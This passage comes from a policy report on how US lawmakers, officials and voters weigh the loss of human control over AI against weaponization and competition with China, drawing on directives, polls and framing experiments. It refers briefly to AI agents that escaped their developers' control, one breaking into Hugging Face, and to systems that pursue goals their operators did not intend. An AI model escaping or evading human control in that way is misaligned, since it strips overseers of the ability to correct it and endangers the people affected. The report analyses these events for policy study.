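The directive sets conditions for building and using such weapons. When the Pentagon revised it in January 2023, Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the policy, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). The revision added a senior-level oversight group and clarified which offices do what.

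The directive covers what commanders may delegate, which is a separate question from loss of control. Making it stricter would not make a model in a laboratory more obedient, and the question of who should decide to kill would remain even if models obeyed perfectly.

The 2012 directive overlaps with the loss-of-control warning in one respect. It aimed to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning attacks that nobody wanted, and such an attack would be a loss of control if the weapon's operators could not stop it. The causes it gives as examples include human error, malfunctions, coding errors and enemy hacking, which are all ways for a sound system to break or for an enemy to interfere with it. The list is open-ended, but it doesn't mention a system that works well while pursuing something its operators did not intend, and testers who look for breakdowns may not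 look for that.

NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive, and called for annual reviews after that. Trump wanted the new version to respect the chain of command and account for how fast AI is changing. Emil Michael had told senators in May that the existing version needed updating.

Within a week, Senator Ruben Gallego, who later questioned the China argument at the "Rogue AI" hearing, warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter that a rapid update could endanger American troops and allies (Gallego, 2026). He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if it shortened testing, sped up fielding, or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment over force. Testing matters to both debates because shorter trials would leave less time to discover that a weapon behaves in unintended ways.

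Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued in July for the more modest step of using the update to tighten the definitions, because the term "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning and people routinely confuse it with related terms, including the new idea of "agentic warfare". NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described the directive as a relatively obscure document that had become central to the argument over military AI. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the September deadline.

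The department went ahead with the weapons anyway. On September 30, the day senators heard about rogue agents, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, to build drones and other robotic systems for all the services. He listed "superintelligence" among the things that had already made cheap precision strikes widespread, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The administration had come to use the word as a synonym for AI. Hegseth can't have meant AI that far exceeds the best humans, because drone strikes don't involve it.

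### What officials have orders to look for

Both presidents told the intelligence agencies to assess foreign threats related to AI. NSM-25 asked for a review of intelligence priorities to improve the detection of foreign threats to the American AI industry, and for a list of the most plausible ways foreign actors could disrupt the AI supply chain. NSPM-11 directs the director of national intelligence to prioritize foreign AI technologies, uses and policies that threaten the United States.

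Intelligence agencies exist to study foreign threats, and an analyst could fairly use the newer instruction to study a Chinese laboratory that lost control of a model, but not an American one. Under Biden, the AI Safety Institute had to fill that gap by reporting to the president each year on its tests of frontier models, which covered system autonomy among other subjects. Trump's memorandum rescinded that requirement. The NSA benchmarks American models for cyber capabilities, but not for whether they obey.

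Secrecy makes it hard to be sure that nobody in government does this work. NSM-25 had a classified annex, and its public text mentions only one of the annex's subjects, countering adversaries' use of AI. NSPM-11 called for its own annex within 90 days, on unspecified "sensitive national security issues". The NSA's benchmark is also classified. Any of these could contain tests for models that deceive their overseers. The public texts show only that two administrations chose to talk openly about rivals and hackers, and that the Trump administration left the evasion of human control out of its review of frontier models.

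Secrecy also hurts developers, who can't easily prepare for a test they aren't allowed to read about. Dean Ball, the critic of the Commission's AGI race, was the primary author of the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan. After the export controls, he complained that the rules for getting a model approved kept changing and were secret "even to the administration itself". He was about to join OpenAI, which had an interest in clearer rules, but his account fits officials' shifting demands of Anthropic.

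### The dialogue with Beijing

When Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026, he and Trump agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of dangerous incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and expected a first meeting by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, by the White House's account, the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The talks could therefore be about ordinary AI, such as chatbots, despite their name.

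The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) covered a November 10 speech in which Bessent gave more detail. He expected the United States and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He also cautioned that their rivalry would continue. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

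Bessent's phrase about human judgment "in command" could mean that people decide when to launch a missile, or that people can still correct a system that has stopped obeying them. Directive 3000.09 treats these two problems separately. Xi was less ambiguous when he met Trump in Shenzhen on November 19, calling for closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks and to ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

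Global Times is a state-run paper, and a sentence in a summit readout does not bind China. Xi also had other reasons to be agreeable, since the Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers three days earlier and China wanted to prevent further controls. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese readout promised more cooperation on AI but that the leaders announced no major breakthrough. The US government had not yet published its own account. Still, Xi chose to raise the subject with Trump in person, and anyone who claims that Beijing has no interest in keeping AI under control now has to explain why he did.

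The incident channel is the most concrete product of the talks. It would be useful in a case like July's if an agent got out of an American company and into a Chinese one. But Washington can pass on only what it knows, and no federal law obliges an AI company to report that it has lost control of a model. OpenAI and Anthropic each took weeks or months to realize what their own agents had done. A Chinese laboratory might be just as slow, or might tell its government and nobody else. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December, at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.

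## Polls, framing experiments and counts of what lawmakers say

When pollsters ask Americans to choose between safety rules for AI and faster development, most choose the rules, though President Trump has been reluctant to add guardrails. The size of that majority depends heavily on how the question describes each option, and few questions mention losing control of AI.

### Making people choose

In 2025 Gallup surveyed a nationally representative sample of adults with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that works on technology and national security. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. Another 9 percent put speed ahead of the rules, and 11 percent were unsure. Support for the rules was 88 percent among Democrats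 and 79 percent among Republicans and independents.

Gallup's question does not mention China or loss of control. It also combines safety with data security, so someone who worries only about hackers stealing medical records could choose the rules, and Gallup did not ask which rules people had in mind. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, who wants much stricter AI policy, told listeners after the 2026 elections that four in five Americans wanted to keep "AI safety rules", apparently citing this result without mentioning data security.

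Other pollsters offered different choices. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for tighter regulation, had YouGov survey 1,001 people in 2023, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. AIPI polled another 1,040 people in June 2024 and gave the results to TIME. *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* (2025) reports the polling firm Change Research's survey of 2,299 registered voters in March 2025. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* covers 1,001 registered voters interviewed in December 2025. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling effort, asked people to consider the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI before they answered.

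| Poll | Cautious option | Fast option | Cautious | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | Keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer such rules | 80% | 9% |
| AIPI, 2023 | Slow AI development down | Speed it up | 72% | 8% |
| Fox News, 2025 | Develop AI carefully, to manage potential risks | Advance rapidly, to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% | About 20% |
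| Change Research, 2025 | Strict rules to make AI safe and fair, even if they slow innovation | Fewer rules, to promote innovation and competitiveness, even at more risk | 62% | 20% |
| AIPI, 2024 | Restrict powerful AI for safety | Build it as fast as possible to outpace China | 50% | 23% |
| America's New Majority Project | Limit AI development, after considering the Chinese threat | Develop AI as quickly as possible, after considering the same threat | 50% | 33% |

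Caution has its narrowest lead in the last two rows, where the question emphasizes China most. But Fox's question also named China, and about four in five voters still chose caution. Its cautious option is hard to oppose because it sounds like ordinary prudence and mentions no drawbacks. When AIPI asked people in 2024 to endorse actual restrictions, support fell to half. In the same poll, 75 percent of each party preferred a "careful" approach when the question described it as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which is about weaponization.

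The polls also differ in date, sample, and probably how easily people could say they were unsure, so the table can't isolate the effect of wording. Sponsor bias doesn't explain the pattern, because Gallup and Fox, which have no campaign on AI regulation, found majorities for caution at least as large as AIPI's.

America's New Majority Project asked the same question before and after respondents considered the threat from China. Afterward, 33 percent wanted AI developed as quickly as possible, which the project calls "a 14% increase". If that means percentage points, the share started at about 19 percent. Half of the respondents still wanted limits. The poll is the most direct polling evidence that the China argument changes opinions, and the change is substantial. It probably overstates the effect, though, because it had no comparison group and people who have just read about a threat can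 guess how the pollster expects their answers to change. The project also didn't remind respondents that the United States might lose control of the AI it built.

Change Research asked about the tradeoff most directly. Its April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters, reported in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026), asked about stricter rules that might give China the lead, and a majority still wanted them. More Republicans favored the rules than opposed them. But a year earlier the firm also found majorities in favor of keeping America's lead and of slowing China's progress, so voters care about the competition too.

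The options in the table also included no information about how much safer caution would make voters or how far the country would fall behind China. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2025) went further and presented 1,202 adults with the argument that regulation harms innovation. Many found it persuasive, but majorities in both parties still backed five proposals for AI regulation that were before Congress.

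### Asking about one goal at a time

Polls that ask only about American leadership in AI seem to support the White House. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that the public and policy are in sync, "at least for now". This doesn't contradict Swartz, since people can want the US to lead in AI and still accept limits on how fast it is developed.

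How strongly Americans appear to want to lead in AI depends on how a pollster groups their answers. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43 percent of 3,488 adults surveyed in June called it extremely or very important that the United States be the world leader in AI, and another 34 percent called it somewhat important. The combined 77 percent is close to the 79 percent in Gallup's survey who said it was important for the country to have more advanced AI than others. An advocate could accurately report that about three-quarters of Americans consider leadership at least somewhat important, or that fewer than half consider it at least very important.

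Pew also found that leadership in AI was extremely or very important to 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats, and to 56 percent of people aged 65 and over compared with 26 percent of those under 30. Some officials warn about losing the lead, but only 12 percent of adults thought the United States was more advanced than China in AI, while 36 percent thought China was ahead.

The best evidence of public opinion on loss of control itself comes from a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research center at the University of Chicago. The poll, reported on October 8 in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), asked people to rate several goals on the same scale. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same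 about competing with China. Because the same people rated both goals, the gap is more informative than a comparison between two polls. It still doesn't show what people would give up for either goal, since they could rate both as important. They may also have understood "human control" in several ways, including a doctor checking a computer's diagnosis.

The poll appeared a week after the Senate's "Rogue AI" hearing and less than three months after the break-in at Hugging Face became public, but it can't show that those events caused the concern. AIPI had found 72 percent in favor of slowing down AI in 2023, long before either event.

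CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults from September 16 to 18, 2026. Most worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, and even more worried about people using it to harm others (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). The public, like Congress, is more worried about weaponization than loss of control. Most respondents also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, and very few wanted to stop development.

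### The November 2026 exit poll

After the midterm elections, Lau and colleagues wrote that voters appeared to have given lawmakers a mandate on AI. They cited an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, report that 23 percent called the issue "crucial" to their vote for Congress and 33 percent called it a "major" factor. But they describe the question as being about data centers alone, while CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) uses the phrase "AI data centers".

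People object to data centers for reasons that have nothing to do with AI escaping human control. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) reports an August poll of 1,000 adults in which 65 percent opposed building a data center in their community. Asked to explain in their own words, 28 percent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 percent quality of life and 10 percent utility bills. Another 13 percent expressed a broad distrust of AI and the industry, the only one of these groups that could include people worried about loss of control.

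Opposition to data centers is partly linked to opinion about AI itself. CBS found that most voters expected AI to do more harm than good, and that these voters opposed local data centers. But when voters picked their most important issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second. The exit polls are good evidence that AI infrastructure had become a political liability, but weak evidence that voters wanted Congress to act on loss of control.

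### Experiments on how to describe the danger

A poll can show what people think when they hear one description of AI. To find out whether a different description would change their minds, researchers have to assign descriptions at random and compare the answers.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the common complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, all American except for 1,500 in Britain. Participants saw five news headlines, with short introductions, about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI, except for a control group, which saw none.

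Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, a small effect that appeared in both experiments that used the scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In the second experiment, readers of these headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the result narrowly missed the usual standard of significance after correction for multiple tests and did not reappear in the larger third experiment. People thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones whatever they had read.

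These experiments are strong evidence against the claim that individuals can worry about only one thing at a time. They are weaker evidence about Washington because, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanize AI, points out, they don't show how institutions divide their funding, expertise and attention. A committee that spends a hearing on extinction, for example, has less time that day for deepfakes. The extinction headlines that participants read also didn't mention national security or China.

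*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a study by people who want stronger AI regulation, came closer to testing the security framing. It surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to learn which of 18 messages, three on each of six themes, would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling.

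Messages about jobs and children did best. Those about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, especially with Trump voters and the oldest respondents, and existential risk came last overall. The result suggests that a warning about weapons has a better chance than a warning about extinction with the voters Republican members depend on. But the method ranks messages against each other and doesn't show whether any changed an opinion. With only three messages per theme, one clumsy message can also drag down a theme's average, as happened with one about an AI therapist. Loss of control was not a separate theme, so the results don't show how it would do if a general explained it as a defense problem.

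The rivalry with China was the subject of an older experiment by Zhang and Dafoe, who surveyed 2,000 Americans in 2018. As GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes it, everyone first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning between the two countries. Some then read a short news article with one of three messages:

- A National Security Council official said the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China.
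- Elon Musk said the arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- Stephen Hawking gave the same warning and appealed to the common good of humanity.

Respondents then said whether they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, even if this worsened the arms race, and that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. On average they weakly agreed with both. Only Musk's message had a clear effect, reducing agreement with more military investment by 27 percent. The appeal to stay ahead of China had little effect, perhaps because the introduction about an arms race had already reminded everyone, including the control group, of the rivalry.

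The experiment is old, and the danger it described was a war between people, so it can't establish how Americans would now weigh loss of control against China. Its more durable finding is that many respondents did not think they had to choose between investment and cooperation. Zhang and Dafoe concluded that anyone who warns about an arms race has to explain that one policy may undermine the other.

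*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an experiment in seven countries including the United States, presented people with randomly varied packages of AI rules. On average, they preferred safety to innovation in every field, and international rules to national ones, most clearly for military AI. Americans, however, had no clear preference between national and international rules, which makes it harder to assume that they would support a treaty with China. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta's *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (2025), an experiment with 2,142 Americans, found that positive messages about AI's effect on the environment reduced support for regulation. Messages about beating China might have the same effect.

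None of these experiments randomly assigned people to hear about loss of control as a national-security threat. A direct test would give three groups the same facts about an incident such as the Hugging Face break-in, but describe it to one group as a step toward extinction, to another as a failure of national defense and to the third as a corporate accident. Half of each group would also read the China argument. Researchers would then ask about a specific measure, such as mandatory testing, and ask again some weeks later, since reactions may fade.

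### Counting speeches and votes

Voters' answers to pollsters, lawmakers' speeches and lawmakers' votes are different things and need to be measured separately.

Counts of lawmakers' public actions measure their interest in oversight. Tech Policy Press tracks their statements promising investigations of technology companies, including AI companies, as Lau and colleagues describe. One can also count the members of the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, roughly 6 percent of the House, and the Democrats who signed the August letters to OpenAI and Anthropic. But a member can want an investigation of a company's chip sales, or join a caucus that also promises to protect American leadership, without believing that AI might escape human control.

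Searching transcripts for key words would count the wrong things, because officials also use "loss of control", "superintelligence" and "alignment" in other senses. A search would also miss members who warn of systems that "go rogue". A sound count would need at least these steps:

1. Choose the texts in advance, such as every hearing on AI by a fixed set of committees and all floor speeches, so that a few dramatic hearings don't dominate.
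2. Have two people independently read each passage and record whether the member warns about loss of control, asks about it, dismisses it or is really discussing weaponization.
3. Record whether the member calls it a security threat and whether the same speech contains the China argument.
4. Divide by the total amount of discussion of AI, which has grown so much that almost any phrase would become more common.
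5. Follow the same members over time. The 2026 elections replaced many members of Congress, so warnings could become more frequent without anyone having changed his or her mind.

Even a careful count of what lawmakers say would not show that the security framing had persuaded any of them. Witnesses and staff supply many of the words, and a senator may use national-security language because a bill needs votes on the armed services committees.

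Votes are harder to interpret. When the House passed its defense bill in July 2026, members were voting on the entire bill, so the result is almost no evidence of what they thought of its program for reporting AI incidents. A recorded vote on an amendment about loss of control alone would be much better evidence. Sponsoring a bill is evidence of intermediate strength, since it commits a member publicly to a text but carries little political risk if the bill never leaves committee.

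Such votes have not yet taken place, so estimates of support are guesses. Wiblin thinks some AI measures might get 70, 80 or even 90 votes in the Senate. He is most confident of support for stopping China from stealing model weights and for tightening chip controls. He is less sure about mandatory incident reporting and kill switches, the measures on his list that bear most directly on loss of control, and he doubts that two-thirds of Congress would yet vote to slow the AI race.
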